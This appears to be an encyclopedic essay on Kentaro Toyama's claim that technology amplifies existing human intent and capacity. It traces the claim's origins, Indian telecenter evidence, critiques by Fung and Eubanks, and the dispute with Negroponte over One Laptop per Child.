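# Kentaro Toyama's "law of amplification": early statements, critics and replies

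## What Toyama claimed and how the claim was first stated

The law of amplification is the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama's thesis about technology and social change. He argues that technology mainly magnifies what people and institutions already want to do and are able to do. In his view, a computer can help a good school teach better or a corrupt office steal more, but it cannot supply missing competence or goodwill. Toyama developed the thesis in talks, essays and an academic paper in 2010 and 2011, after five years of trying to reduce poverty with electronics.

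His target was ICT4D ("information and communication technologies for development"), a field that applies computers, phones and the internet to global poverty. In a passage that Inside Higher Ed quoted in 2010, Toyama traced ICT4D to two developments that coincided. Aid organizations had grown "eager for novel solutions to nearly intractable socioeconomic challenges", and a very successful technology industry was moving into poor countries.

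In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), Toyama collected some of the high expectations people had for technology. A Berkeley engineering group under Eric Brewer had listed technology, along with good governance, "among the greatest enablers for improved quality of life". Michael Best, a pioneer of the field, had proposed that the internet should be a human right. In a 2008 headline, the New York Times asked whether the cellphone could help end global poverty. Nicholas Negroponte founded One Laptop Per Child to give poor children their own computers, and by late 2010 it had handed out about two million, according to Inside Higher Ed.

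Toyama told VOA that he grew up on biographies of Edison, Newton and Einstein, convinced that science and technology would make the world a better place. *Putting Technology in Its Place* (Bergstein, 2015) recounts that he took a doctorate in computer science, worked on machine vision at Microsoft, and moved to Bangalore in 2004 to help lead the company's new research laboratory. Over five years he contributed to more than 50 projects, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Pilots often went well, but then nobody could repeat them. In *Technology Is Not the Answer* (2011), Toyama described how his team replaced some of the village computers of a sugarcane cooperative near Mumbai with a mobile-phone system. The new system was faster and cheaper, and the farmers preferred it, but "internal political dysfunction at the cooperative" kept the team from expanding it. He left Microsoft in 2009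 and became a visiting researcher at Berkeley, where he turned such experiences into a general claim.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In November 2010, Toyama argued in *Can Technology End Poverty?*, an essay for the magazine *Boston Review*, that a technology, however well designed, is "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity" and can replace neither. He called this claim the "magnification thesis". He reprinted the essay's central passage in a post on the blog he wrote in the character of a court jester.

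Toyama put the same idea in arithmetical terms in the 2011 paper, which he presented in Seattle at the iConference, a meeting of information researchers. He wrote that information technologies have "a multiplicative, and not additive, effect on human and institutional intent and ...". He described technology as a mere tool that "multiplies human capacity in the direction of human intent". Capacity, which determines the size of the result, is whatever lets people get things done, including education, skills, social ties, self-confidence, money and organization. Intent, which determines the direction, is what people want to bring about, for good or ill.

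Toyama argued against "additive" theories, his name for the view that a technology brings a benefit of its own wherever someone introduces it. He also counted many critics of technology as additive theorists, because a person who thinks that the internet harms every society it enters also believes that the technology has an effect of its own, though a harmful one.

Toyama drew three conclusions for development work. Technology cannot substitute for missing institutional capacity or human intent. It tends to widen existing inequalities, because people who can do more get more out of the same tool. And technology projects do best when they support efforts that already work, instead of trying to repair or replace broken institutions.

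Toyama's example of constructive amplification was Digital Green, a project he oversaw at Microsoft Research that uses locally recorded how-to videos to teach small farmers better practices. In the Boston Review essay, he wrote that it was ten times as cost-effective as ordinary agricultural advice at persuading farmers to adopt those practices. He added that its growth was limited by the number of groups already doing good advisory work, not by the number of camcorders. That fits the thesis but hardly tests it, since the tenfold figure compares advice with videos to advice without them. Testing the thesis would require comparing strong and weak organizations that receive the same videos.

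An invented example illustrates the difference between adding and multiplying. If a single number measures how much good a clinic does in a year, a new technology could either add 50 to every clinic's number or double it.

| Clinic (invented) | Before | If technology adds 50 | If technology doubles results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Badly run | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Staff never come | 0 | 50 | 0 |
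| Sells fake medicine | −40 | 10 | −80 |

If technology multiplies a clinic's effect by two, an empty clinic still does nothing and one that sells fake medicine does twice the harm. If technology instead adds a fixed benefit, the empty clinic starts to do good and the seller of fake medicine does a little good too. Few people would defend the additive view if asked directly, but Toyama complained that calls for universal access to technology tacitly depend on it.

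Doubling both clinics' results widens the gap between them from 90 to 180 but leaves the ratio at ten to one. Yet Toyama wrote in the paper that technology helps the rich get "proportionately richer", which can happen only if the better-off get a larger multiplier. If the well-run clinic triples its results while the badly run one improves by half, 100 and 10 become 300 and 15, a ratio of twenty to one. Toyama did give reasons to expect unequal multipliers. He argued that people differ in their access to technology, in their capacity to use it and in what they want from it. But these are further empirical claims, which don't follow from the effect being "multiplicative".

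A similar point applies to his statement that where capacity is "infinitesimal", as among people who never got a basic education, no amount of technology will turn things around. Strictly, that holds only when capacity is zero, because a large enough multiplier turns even a tiny capacity into a large result. To rule this out, Toyama again needs multipliers that shrink as capacity shrinks. That is plausible for a computer, since someone who cannot read gets little from a faster one, but less obviously true of a device that anyone can use within minutes.

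The example also suggests how to test the claim. Researchers could run a randomized trial that includes both strong and weak institutions, assigning the program by lot so that they can attribute differences in outcome to it. If the technology simply adds, both kinds should gain about equally. If it multiplies, the strong should gain more and the weakest almost nothing. If the weak gain most, the technology is substituting for what they lack, which Toyama denies. For the test to be fair, researchers would have to measure intent and capacity before the technology arrives. Otherwise they could attribute any success to hidden capacity and any failure to its absence.

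### Earlier versions of the idea

Toyama described amplification as close to common wisdom in everyday talk, not as his own discovery. His example was the American debate over guns. One side says that people do the killing, while the other says that guns make killing easier and so bring out violence that would have stayed latent or done less damage. Both can be right if a gun amplifies what its owner intends. Toyama found the principle only occasionally in research on information technology.

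Toyama gave most credit to Philip Agre, a scholar of information and politics, whose 2002 article "Real-Time Politics" set out an "amplification model" of the internet. Agre thought it was a mistake for researchers to ask about the internet's "impact" on democracy, because the question presupposes that the impact has one direction whatever the institutions around it. In Agre's account the internet "changes nothing on its own" but can amplify existing forces, and those amplified forces might then change something. Toyama enthusiastically adopted the first half of that idea. The second half is more open-ended, because political forces push against each other, and if a technology strengthens some of them more than others, the result can be a new balance of power. Toyama allowed for this at the end of his paper, where one of his questions for later research was how amplified forces interact.

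His source for the claim about inequality was older. In 1970 Phillip Tichenor and colleagues proposed the "knowledge gap hypothesis": when mass media spread information, people of higher social and economic status absorb more of it. Less educated people may also learn something, but the gap between the groups grows. Tichenor and colleagues gave four reasons: more educated people acquire knowledge more easily, start with more background information, have more social connections, and are more likely to look for information. The multiplier is therefore larger for people of higher status, which supports the stronger version of Toyama's inequality claim in a way that plain doubling does not. However, the hypothesis is about knowledge, not income or health.

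Toyama also drew on Mark Warschauer's studies of computers in schools, and he noted in passing that standard economic models already multiply technology by human capital to get output. He did not dwell on the fact that if output is simply the product of the two, an economy with no technology produces nothing, whereas a signal remains when its amplifier is off. In his account, people can accomplish things without any device, which is why he thought investment in people could come first.

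### From "ten myths" to a "law"

Toyama developed the thesis in public over about a year. He was scheduled to speak at Stanford on February 25, 2010, about the gap between the world's 1.4 billion internet users and the "very different 1.4 billion people" below the World Bank's poverty line, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Ten Myths of Technology and Development* (2010). The first of the ten myths summarized in Stanford CDDRL's *Kentaro Toyama* is that some new technology will save the world, as people once believed of television. The talk's title did not yet name a single principle behind the myths. In May he gave a TEDxTokyo talk titled "The Myth of Scale", his name for the mistaken belief that spreading a technology widely also spreads its benefits. He used the phrase again as a heading in the 2011 paper.

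The blog, *The ICT4D Jester*, was running by July 2010. In a post from that month, The Jester (2010) passed on a rumor that his musings on the myths had led one or two students at a summer school in India to reconsider the field, though he admitted that most of the students seemed invigorated. He also argued with readers on the blog. After the Boston Review essay came out, a commenter named Pedro Ferreira objected that nobody can tell in advance which conditions a technology will magnify, and suggested that projects aimed only at the poor might slow the widening of the gap. The Jester answered that they might, provided the institutions behind them were committed to the poor, but that building up poor people's own capabilities would help them more. Ferreira then asked whose intent a technology magnifies, since every society contains conflicting intents, and argued that a technology that strengthens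 the oppressed against a militia may change the aim of the system as a whole. The Jester did not reply.

The Boston Review forum gave the thesis its widest early hearing and its most serious opponents. Eight people responded to the essay:

- Jenny Aker and Dean Karlan, both development economists
- Christine Zhenwei Qiang of the World Bank
- Ignacio Mas of the Gates Foundation
- Nathan Eagle, who, as the Santa Fe Institute reported, had put his academic career on hold to find ways of paying people in poor countries for small tasks done over their phones
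- Archon Fung, a political scientist
- Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the internet and politics
- Nicholas Negroponte of One Laptop Per Child

Inside Higher Ed's columnist judged that most of the respondents defended ICT4D to some degree, and would also have liked to hear from a trade unionist in Bolivia or a democracy activist in Thailand. Karlan accepted nearly everything in the essay and asked mainly for better evaluation. Mas disagreed more strongly, denying in Boston Review that scale is a myth and citing improved seeds and vaccines.

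In his closing reply, Toyama sorted the objections into three kinds. Some respondents thought that good design would release technology's potential. Others would accept technology if it served a recognized goal such as education. Several pointed to cases of real benefit, above all mobile phones. Toyama conceded that technology can do good, and added two pieces of advice that his thesis had so far only implied. People who want to use technology for development should first find institutions that already get good results and then design tools for them. People deciding between technology and human capital should invest first in whichever is scarcer. The second rule can favor technology, since a country with many trained nurses but no equipment should buy equipment. Toyama allowed for such cases but believed that in the poorest countries the shortage was nearly always of human capital.

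Toyama and Negroponte continued their quarrel in person on December 2, 2010, on a panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Rachel Glennerster and José Gómez-Márquez. Fung moderated. The Jester (2010), in *Ideas Matter*, reported "some drama on stage" but nothing new in the panelists' views.

In the acknowledgments of his February 2011 iConference paper, Toyama called the Boston Review essay a "non-academic version" of the paper. The paper supplied the idea's scholarly origins, the explicit contrast between multiplying and adding, and a comparison with television, which had raised similar hopes in an earlier generation. Toyama presented the result as an outline for others to develop, and left open whether the idea of amplification itself might need adjusting.

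A month later, the journalist James Fallows gave Toyama space for guest posts on *The Atlantic*'s website. In "Technology Is Not the Answer", dated March 28, 2011, Toyama extended his thesis beyond poor countries to the United States, and to much besides electronics. He coined the acronym TIPS for technologies, institutions, policies and systems, all of which he thought depend on underlying intent and capacity. For example, elections alone do not make a working democracy, and free markets do more for the well connected. He also said he would from then on call good intent and capacity "virtue". DailyGood, which reposted the piece, gave the working title of the book he was writing as *A Different Kind of Growth*.

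His main American evidence, which he had already used in the forum reply, was that the poverty rate had stayed at around 13 percent for four decades while the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone arrived. This is weak support. Aker had objected in Boston Review to the same kind of inference about poor countries, noting that poverty in Niger rose as phones spread but nobody knows how much it would have risen without them. In his reply, Toyama partly conceded that technology might be helping Americans as much as it could and still only keeping them where they were. If so, the flat poverty rate is compatible with an additive benefit that other forces cancelled out.

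The post also contains a retreat. Readers had asked how, without new technology, anyone could have raised $10 million for Haiti through text messages. Toyama still thought that amplification explained it, but he wrote that even if it did not, intent matters more than technology. This claim about relative importance is much easier to defend than the claim that technology only amplifies.

Until then, Toyama had called the idea a "theory", a "thesis" or a "model". He began calling it a "law" in his 2015 book, *Geek Heresy*. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the definition of the "Law of Amplification" from its second chapter, which is that technology's "primary effect is to amplify human forces", as a lever does. Toyama also used a new image. In a passage that appears in a review by Seliger (2015), also titled *Geek Heresy*, he wrote that technology, even when everyone has an equal share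 of it, "isn't a bridge, but a jack" that widens existing disparities. If equal shares multiply everyone's starting position by the same factor, the absolute gap widens but the ratio stays the same.

Toyama's label for the claim therefore grew stronger while his wording grew more cautious. In 2010 he described technology as "only" a magnifier, but in 2015 he described magnifying as its "primary" effect. A single clear case in which a technology made up for missing capacity would refute the 2010 version, whereas refuting the 2015 version would require showing that such cases are common or large.

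## Village computer centers and the question of where intent and capacity come from

Toyama's Boston Review essay opens at a telecenter in Retawadi, India, where parents were paying customers. A telecenter is like an internet café, but a government, charity, university or company usually helps set it up in a poor community, hoping to speed development there. In India the usual word was "kiosk". *Rural Kiosks in India* (Toyama, Kiri and colleagues, 2004) reported estimates of as many as 150 kiosk projects across the country, many of which had or planned thousands of sites. Fees from families mattered because many operators bought their own equipment under a franchise and had to earn the money back.

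### What telecenters promised and what happened

Toyama recounts in the 2011 paper that supporters of telecenters hoped for distance education for every child, medical care at a distance, and government services that villagers could reach without going through a corrupt official. One paper suggested that telecenters could double village incomes, and there were several calls for one in each of India's 640,000 villages. There were some successes. A telecenter in south India reported that a video call with an agricultural expert had saved a farmer's okra crop and over a hundred dollars, in a region where people earned at most a couple of dollars a day. An operator in the north earned three times as much after opening a computer training center.

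Most telecenters did far worse. Running one in a typical rural area cost over $100 a month, which most could not raise, and many closed within months or years. For *PC Kiosk Trends in Rural India*, Toyama, Kiri and colleagues surveyed operators and customers of two for-profit kiosk companies, Drishtee and n-Logue, and found that the kiosks were still struggling to sustain themselves as businesses. In a research review for people planning kiosks, Kuriyan and Toyama wrote that researchers had recently become more skeptical of kiosks' long-term value. *Social Diffusion of Telecenters*, a study of a project in Tamil Nadu, found that only a small share of villagers used the kiosks, although many had been open for well over a year. The project had 39 kiosks when the research was done in June 2003, and 77 a year later.

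The people who did come mostly wanted entertainment. Young men played games, watched movies and looked at pornography, and families bought heavily retouched photographs of themselves. Services for health, education or finding work attracted much less interest.

These failures show that telecenters earned less than they cost, but the telecenters may still have done some good. A hundred dollars a month is more than the income of a person who lives on two dollars a day. A kiosk could therefore give every customer a small benefit, as an additive theory predicts, and still go bankrupt. Toyama himself described the research on telecenters as "limited in rigor and scale".

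Toyama's case for amplification rests mainly on the few telecenters that did well. According to his paper, nearly all of them had either a devoted non-profit behind them or a talented entrepreneur who earned money in several ways. A local "champion" kept appearing in studies of telecenters, and Toyama concluded that the presence of such a person was "the single best predictor of success". He inferred that the computers had amplified the champion's intent and capacity, and that other telecenters had little of either to amplify.

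Toyama describes champions as people who find money, get training, market new ideas and do whatever else keeps the project going. If researchers recognize champions by these achievements, it is no surprise that telecenters with champions survive. A stronger test would use characteristics that researchers can observe before a kiosk opens. *Internet Kiosks in Rural India* (Kendall and Singh, 2006) came closer to this, finding that location, age and caste affected success but gender and education did not. Education is on Toyama's list of what makes up capacity, so its lack of effect counts somewhat against the thesis. He could answer that age and caste bring social ties, which are also on the list.

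### Three ways technology widens gaps

In the 2011 paper, Toyama uses telecenters to explain why technology should be expected to widen inequality. He names three mechanisms and argues that removing one leaves the others in place.

Differential access means that richer people can get more technology, and technology that suits them better. A computer costs money to buy, run, repair and replace. Manufacturers also design for customers who can pay, so hardware is built for a steady power supply and most software in Africa is in European languages, although the continent has over 2,000 languages. People don't buy products that don't suit them, so companies see no market in designing for these people. Telecenters were supposed to break this cycle by bringing computers to the poor, but many charged fees, which shut out the poorest villagers. In Indian villages where castes live in separate quarters,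 organizers tended to put telecenters in the busy upper-caste section, which kept lower-caste villagers away.

Differential capacity means that people with the same technology can do different amounts with it. Toyama thought this was perhaps the most important mechanism, and illustrated it with a thought experiment in which a researcher and a poor farmer each try to raise money online. Telecenter customers were often educated young men, because few other villagers could operate a computer and read what was on the internet. Toyama compared hoping that the internet would educate people who lacked education to expecting a student driver "to drive herself to driving lessons". Among telecenter operators, those with a talent for marketing did better.

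Differential motivation means that people want different things from technology. Toyama cites the games and movies in the telecenters as evidence, but he doesn't condemn the people who used the computers for them. He points out that well-paid office workers don't spend their evenings studying budgeting on their phones either, and that a person who has done 14 hours of manual labor has more reason to want entertainment. He still maintains that poor people are on average less likely to have habits of self-improvement. He relies here on development workers such as Deep Joshi, a co-founder of the Indian non-profit PRADAN, who observed that many farmers hardly believe their own efforts can change anything.

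The evidence for this mechanism is the weakest of the three. Motivation can widen a gap only if it differs between rich and poor, and Toyama's comparison with office workers suggests that it differs little. Kendall and Singh likewise found that villagers used information technology in ways "not so different" from users in rich countries. If so, a shared taste for entertainment may explain why telecenters disappointed their sponsors, but it does not explain why telecenters would leave the poor further behind.

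### The myth of scale

Toyama thought telecenter programs kept expanding despite these results because of what he called the myth of scale. In the essay, he described this myth as "the religion of telecenter proponents", a line that LIRNEasia, an Asian think tank on communications policy, quoted on its website. In his view, these proponents measured progress by the number of villages with a computer and tried to increase that number before confirming that the computers did any good.

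In the paper, Toyama explains why this mistake is appealing. Buying 100,000 computers is much easier than giving 100,000 children a real education, and running a national text-message line for health advice is easier than persuading people to boil their water. An agency under pressure to reach millions of people will therefore prefer the task it can complete by spending money, even if the other would help more. Even that task can be expensive, since running telecenters in all 640,000 Indian villages at $100 a month each would cost about $770 million a year.

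Toyama's comparison shows that computers cannot replace an education, but it does not show that agencies would do more good by spending the money on schools. That would require comparing what each would achieve at the same cost. Two readers raised the issue in comments on LIRNEasia's post. Parvez Iftikhar argued that rural people would find uses for technology, as city dwellers had, if it reached them, and that nobody should deny it to them because they fumble at first. The other asked whether a telecenter was worth $1,000 that could have gone to the health system.

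The paper adds two comparison cases. In 1964 the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm hoped that television would transform schools and farming in poor countries. Half of Indian households later had a set, but broadcasters and viewers mostly chose entertainment, though Toyama acknowledges evidence that cable television empowered rural women in India. Computers in American public libraries are generally thought to help, especially people with low incomes. Toyama attributes the difference to better education and stronger institutions in the United States. That fits his thesis, although the two countries also differ in wealth, how they pay for such services and how much of the internet is in a language people read. The library case fits less well with his claim about inequality. Pedro Ferreira used libraries to make his point to The Jester about slowing the widening of the gap, since wealthier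 people may have computers anyway.

### Archon Fung's defense of trying things out

The political scientist Archon Fung accepted much of this diagnosis in the Boston Review forum and called Toyama's account "sober and nuanced", but he questioned what follows from a high failure rate. He wrote that most projects fail even in Silicon Valley, where people have plenty of skill and motivation. He argued that "what matters is hits and runs rather than the batting average", since one success like the iPhone can make up for several failed products.

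Fung also agreed that technology amplifies motives and capabilities, but he argued that nobody can understand motivation and capacity apart from particular technologies. His three-year-old son could find and play a favorite game on an iPhone, so the capacity a user needs depends on the device. Intentions, too, often become clear only after people have the technology. The companies that brought mobile phones to Nigeria probably did not foresee that people would use them to spread market information, and the organizers of Indian telecenters did not foresee their use for games and pornography.

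Fung proposed "affirmative-action engineering", meaning the design of tools that are especially valuable to disadvantaged people. One example was Ushahidi, a platform that maps reports from the public. Activists first used it to track election violence in Kenya, and others later used it after the earthquake in Haiti. Fung also named Kiirti in India and Cidade Democrática in Brazil, where citizens can report problems with public services. He expected poor people to gain most from improvements because they depend more than others on state schools, roads and policing. He cautioned, however, that any technology is only one part of a solution. For example, market prices sent by phone help a farmer who already has water, good soil and a safe road to market.

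Toyama answered twice, once in his forum reply in Boston Review. There he agreed that design matters but thought that people should first ask whether to use a technology at all. He doubted that engineers could reserve a powerful tool for the poor, because such tools have many uses and "the rich, skilled, and socially connected will make better use of them". He added that online complaints are useless if the government has neither the will nor the budget to act on them.

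His longer answer, *Baseball Analogies*, appeared on his blog on November 17, 2010. Writing as the Jester, he objected that Fung's metaphor made development workers the players and left out poor people. He asked instead whether a better bat would help the worst players catch up with the best. He thought it might help them a little but would help good players more, and that malnourished people who had never played would strike out with any bat. They needed food and batting lessons. He also denied that any technology is progressive in itself. Vaccines are hard to misuse and thumbscrews are hard to use well, but he attributed this to "lopsided magnification" of human intentions, not to an intention inside the device.

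That phrase is a large concession to Fung. If some devices magnify good intentions much more than bad ones, engineers can try to design more of them. The Jester also admitted that giving the worst players the best bats "will help", though he thought it would neither close the gap nor stop the best hitters from getting the best bats. The remaining dispute is over how much good design can achieve, which depends on the tool. Kendall and Singh thought good program design might reduce some social biases, such as those against women, in the kiosks they studied.

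Toyama's point about complaints is sound for a service that only forwards them to an indifferent office. It is less convincing against the other use Fung had in mind, helping reformers campaign for better services. A public record of broken roads may embarrass officials into repairing them. Fung hoped that citizens could change the government's intent, which Toyama treated as fixed. Neither of Toyama's replies mentions Ushahidi, whose reports can be useful to people outside the government.

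Toyama also did not say whether a few large successes could outweigh many failures. If 95 of 100 equally expensive projects achieve nothing and each of the other five produces benefits worth 40 times its cost, the whole program returns twice what it spent. Writing as the Jester after the December 2010 panel that Fung moderated, he did make the related point that development budgets are limited, so agencies that spend money on technology cannot spend it on something cheaper and better. That is a good reason to compare programs, but the comparison might still favor one with many failures. Toyama could have drawn a stronger answer from his own evidence. If a telecenter succeeds because of an exceptional operator, nobody can copy that success the way a company can copy a successful phone millions of times.

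Fung's point that people develop motives and abilities by using technology went almost entirely unanswered. Toyama wrote in the forum that expecting an extension of technology to create intent is "wishful thinking", but he was discussing mobile payments and gave little argument for it. Some of his own research suggests otherwise. *Kelsa+* (Ratan, Satpathy and colleagues, 2009), which Toyama co-authored, studied an office in Bangalore that gave its 35 service staff free use of an internet-connected computer when they were off duty. Over 18 months the workers gained confidence, self-esteem and basic computer skills, and a few improved their English or their career prospects. Toyama counts both skills and self-confidence as part of capacity. The study therefore shows that capacity can grow through use, without prior training. But it was preliminary and covered a single office, whose staff already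 had jobs with a formal employer, so it does not show that computers would do the same in a poor village.

In a smaller example from Toyama's 2011 paper, many of the people who ignored language lessons became proficient at the complicated steps needed to move YouTube videos from a computer to a phone. Their desire for entertainment had led them to learn a technical skill. Such skills may or may not lead to better work later, and Toyama thought the connection between entertainment and income or health was tenuous at best.

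Later evidence on public computers also favors Fung, though with reservations. *Connecting people for development* (Sey, Coward and colleagues, 2013) reports on a five-year study of telecenters, libraries and internet cafés in eight countries, including Bangladesh, Ghana and Brazil. Of the users surveyed, 40 percent named such places as the most important for developing their computer skills, and 50 percent for their internet skills. Over half reported a benefit to their education, and between a quarter and 40 percent reported benefits in areas including income. In several cases, people with less income and education were more likely to report gains in access or skills, the opposite of what one would expect from Toyama's account of inequality.

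But these figures come from users' own reports about places they had chosen to visit, and a survey of open venues leaves out those that failed. Some of the findings also support Toyama. In Bangladesh, users were building skills with staff on hand to teach them, and nearly half needed staff help on all or most visits.

### Power and social structure

Fung thought that Toyama underestimated technology. Other critics agreed with him about technology and thought that he underestimated social structure.

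*If Technology Is Not the Answer, What Is?* (2011), by the American scholar Virginia Eubanks, responded to Toyama's Atlantic post, not the Boston Review essay. Eubanks had reached a similar view of technology in her book *Digital Dead End*. She wrote that computers in the American welfare system could have connected poor families with help and spared caseworkers paperwork, but under the punitive rules in force since 1996 they mostly increased sanctions and surveillance. She also found Toyama's chart of the flat American poverty rate effective against "magical thinking" about technology.

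Eubanks objected to Toyama's solution. He had pictured institutions, policies and the other "TIPS" as the visible tip of an iceberg, with human intent and capacity, or "virtue", as the larger mass below. This reminded Eubanks of Marxism "in reverse". Marx held that a society's politics and ideas rest on its economic arrangements, whereas Toyama put people's intentions at the bottom and institutions on top. She doubted that virtue could support a program of social change and insisted that solutions had to be "systematic and structural, not just individual and organizational".

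Eubanks said she agreed with Toyama if he meant bringing American politics and economics back into line with values such as justice and equality. His Atlantic post partly supports that reading, because he refers to "individual and societal" intent and says that policies need to change. But he adds that the will to change them depends on what people want as consumers and citizens. He would therefore start with what people want and can do, while Eubanks would start with the arrangements that decide whose wants count.

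Tony Roberts (2016) made a similar criticism in a review of *Geek Heresy* for the Journal of Community Informatics. He thought anyone in the field should read the book, and he found its case studies from India compelling. But he argued that Toyama's emphasis on human agency left no room for "any sustained consideration of the structural power inequalities" that hold communities back. He wanted to know how race, gender and class combine to produce inequality, and how communities had used technology to fight it, successfully or not.

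In Toyama's account of caste and telecenters, a lower-caste villager might want to learn to use a computer and be able to, yet stay away because the telecenter is in the upper-caste quarter. Improving the villager's skills would not remove that barrier. Toyama could attribute the exclusion to the upper castes' intent, or to the villager's lack of social ties and hence of capacity. But if "intent and capacity" can include any social arrangement that affects the outcome, the claim that technology amplifies them becomes very hard to refute and no longer helps anyone decide what to change.

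In the 2011 paper, published before both criticisms, Toyama anticipates one version of them. He writes that none of his three mechanisms is meant to "blame the victim", and that any blame belongs to history, social structures and the world's failure to provide good education for everyone. He adds that motivation depends heavily on upbringing and environment. On a half-acre farm, pests, weather and the local seed merchant may affect the harvest more than any amount of work does. A person who grows up there may conclude that effort is pointless, an attitude Toyama calls "sensible", though probably not the best one for escaping poverty.

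This passage refutes the charge that Toyama blames poor people for their poverty, but it does not meet the demand for structural solutions. His main remedy is education, along with the confidence-building and community organizing that Joshi recommended. If the farmer is right that hard work makes little difference, more confidence will not improve the harvest. The farmer may need crop insurance, more land or a second seed merchant. And if motivation depends on whether effort brings results, a technology that makes effort more effective could increase motivation as well as amplify its effects.

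## Computers in schools and the dispute with Nicholas Negroponte

One Laptop per Child (OLPC) aimed to educate children whose schools were failing them, which Toyama thought technology could not do. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, chaired the nonprofit, which set out to design a laptop cheap enough for governments to give one to every child. In a 2005 lecture at the Carnegie Council, he called it "an education project; not a laptop project". In his Boston Review essay, Toyama called that slogan "brazen doublespeak", because OLPC at first expected governments to order a million laptops for $100 million. The price later rose to about $200 per laptop, as Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues report in *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024). Forty countries took part, and Peru had the largest program, with 902,000 laptops.

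### Negroponte's case for laptops

Negroponte took his theory of learning from his colleague Seymour Papert, who thought that children learn how to learn by programming a computer, because they are in effect teaching it. In the 2005 lecture, Negroponte argued that children learn to walk and talk by exploring, until at about six adults tell them to stop and to learn from books and teachers instead. He thought a laptop would let them go on exploring, but that each child needed one to keep. He illustrated this with a story Papert had used to persuade the governor of Maine, about a country that has just invented writing and puts one pencil in each classroom, or twenty pencils in a special room that children may use for an hour a week. In 2002 Maine began giving pupils laptops to take home, and Negroponte reported that truancy fell almost to zero in the grades that received them.

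Negroponte also denied that poor children would get less out of a computer. In 1982 he and Papert had put computers in schools outside Dakar, and he remembered no difference between what those children did and what children in the Boston suburbs did. He told Edutopia that he expected children in remote and rural areas to benefit most, which is the opposite of what Toyama's theory predicts.

Teachers had a small part in this plan. Negroponte wanted their support and described a scheme to train over 100,000 of them in successive waves, but he said that they were not "the major agents of change". By August 2010 he was rejecting the criticism that nobody can give a child a connected laptop and walk away. "You actually can," he said, in a passage that OLPC News transcribed in *New Negropontism*. According to GOOD's *Go Ahead, Give a Kid a Laptop and Walk Away* (2010), he added that half of the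 children using the laptops in Peru were teaching their parents to read and write. Ames (2021), in a history of the project, describes similar stories that he told in 2006 and 2007 as unconfirmed.

Others at OLPC took a milder position. One commented on the OLPC News post that technical and teaching support improved the results, sometimes dramatically, but that laptops and an internet connection were valuable even without such support. Another reader, who had studied a program in Birmingham, Alabama, called that program one of the purest cases of handing out laptops and walking away. A few months after getting the laptops, students there reported using computers less for research and homework and more for chat rooms than before.

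Negroponte replied to Toyama in the Boston Review forum with "Laptops Work", which repeated many of his usual arguments, according to OLPC News' *What we'd like to hear from Nicholas Negroponte*. Pedro Ferreira, the reader who had challenged Toyama's idea of intent, accepted one of the reply's points, that technology creates possibilities that did not exist before. Toyama did not take the reply seriously at first. Writing as The Jester, he filed it under "ICT4D humor", then published a parody in which an imaginary Negroponte recanted.

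The two men disagreed less about amplification than this exchange suggests. Negroponte could have accepted that a laptop only magnifies what a child brings to it, and argued that every child brings plenty of curiosity. Toyama agreed that children have plenty of curiosity, but wrote in the ICT4D Jester's point-by-point answer, *How OLPC is like MasterCard* (2010), that "even innate learners need good adult guidance", because an education takes a decade or more and curiosity does not last that long without help. He thought the most important thing children learn at school may be that effort brings reward, and that they can learn it even from rote teaching if the adults are competent. The dispute is therefore about how much children can learn without good teachers, which researchers can measure.

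### The debate at MIT

At the MIT panel in December 2010, Toyama said that computers help students "if the schools are already good" but tend to hurt schools that work badly, as MIT News reported in *Tech support?*. Negroponte called some of the other panelists' remarks "wrong", "ridiculous" and "nonsense". He said that where technology programs had failed in poor countries, "it's because they were done badly".

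Toyama's claim about harm goes beyond amplification. If a weak school teaches its pupils a little, amplification should help it teach them slightly more. In Boston Review he had predicted only that the best educational technology would have "minimal" impact in failing schools. Computers would do harm only if they took something away, such as teaching time, attention or money. That may well happen, but it is a different mechanism and needs its own evidence.

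Negroponte's defense has a similar weakness. If projects fail because people run them badly, then results depend on how capable those people are, as Toyama argued. The defense also fits poorly with the remark about walking away, since a laptop that teaches children by itself should not depend much on how well adults organize the program. Negroponte could still have blamed failures on broken machines or missing internet connections, which good management can fix without making teachers any better.

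Rachel Glennerster, who directed J-PAL, an MIT center that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, took neither side. She said that studies in India had shown that schools could fit lessons to each pupil's level with or without computers. The important thing for pupils was "making learning more adaptive", and schools should choose the cheapest way to do it. This counts against Negroponte's view that the laptop was essential. It is also a problem for Toyama's law, because software that finds the right level for a pupil whose teacher cannot do so supplies a missing skill, even if a school could have supplied it in another way.

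Much of the argument was about cost. Negroponte said OLPC cost about a dollar per child per week. Glennerster's center had found that treating children for intestinal worms improved attendance and achievement for about 50 cents per child per year, roughly one percent of OLPC's cost.

Toyama thought that even a dollar a week was too low an estimate. His rule of thumb was that the total cost is ten times that of the hardware. He also noted that as many as 30 percent of Uruguay's laptops were out of service in the first year, and calculated that at this rate only 20 to 25 percent would be left after four years. But the 30 percent included machines waiting for repair, so he should not have treated the whole figure as a permanent loss and compounded it. In Peru the laptops lasted much longer. The schools in a large trial reached one laptop per student in 2009, and Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues,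 in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), found that this ratio began to decline in 2014.

Glennerster said that researchers had offered to run randomized trials of OLPC and that the organization had refused, saying that test scores would miss a "transformative" change. Negroponte replied that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank had already assessed the program favorably. The Inter-American Development Bank's preliminary report on Peru, quoted by OLPC News, was more mixed. Teachers and parents had better attitudes and children had better technical skills, but classroom use was falling, and it was too early to see any effect on learning.

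By Toyama's account, Negroponte also said on the panel that nothing is worth doing if its impact has to be measured. Toyama took this to mean that only huge and obvious benefits justify the effort. He replied that measurement is needed when benefits are in dispute, as those of laptops were. He said he would give up his objection if children in Afghanistan learned more from laptops than from the same money spent on running a school.

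### The evidence in Toyama's forum reply

In his reply in Boston Review, Toyama compared giving laptops to broken schools to giving new software to the employees of a failing business, which he said nobody would prescribe. One of the two researchers he cited as evidence was Mark Warschauer, whom he considered arguably the leading expert on technology in education. Warschauer had concluded that computers in American schools serve "to amplify existing forms of inequality". He wrote that installing computers and internet connections in schools with many poor pupils does little by itself to address the serious problems, and can be "counterproductive" if it draws attention away from other needs.

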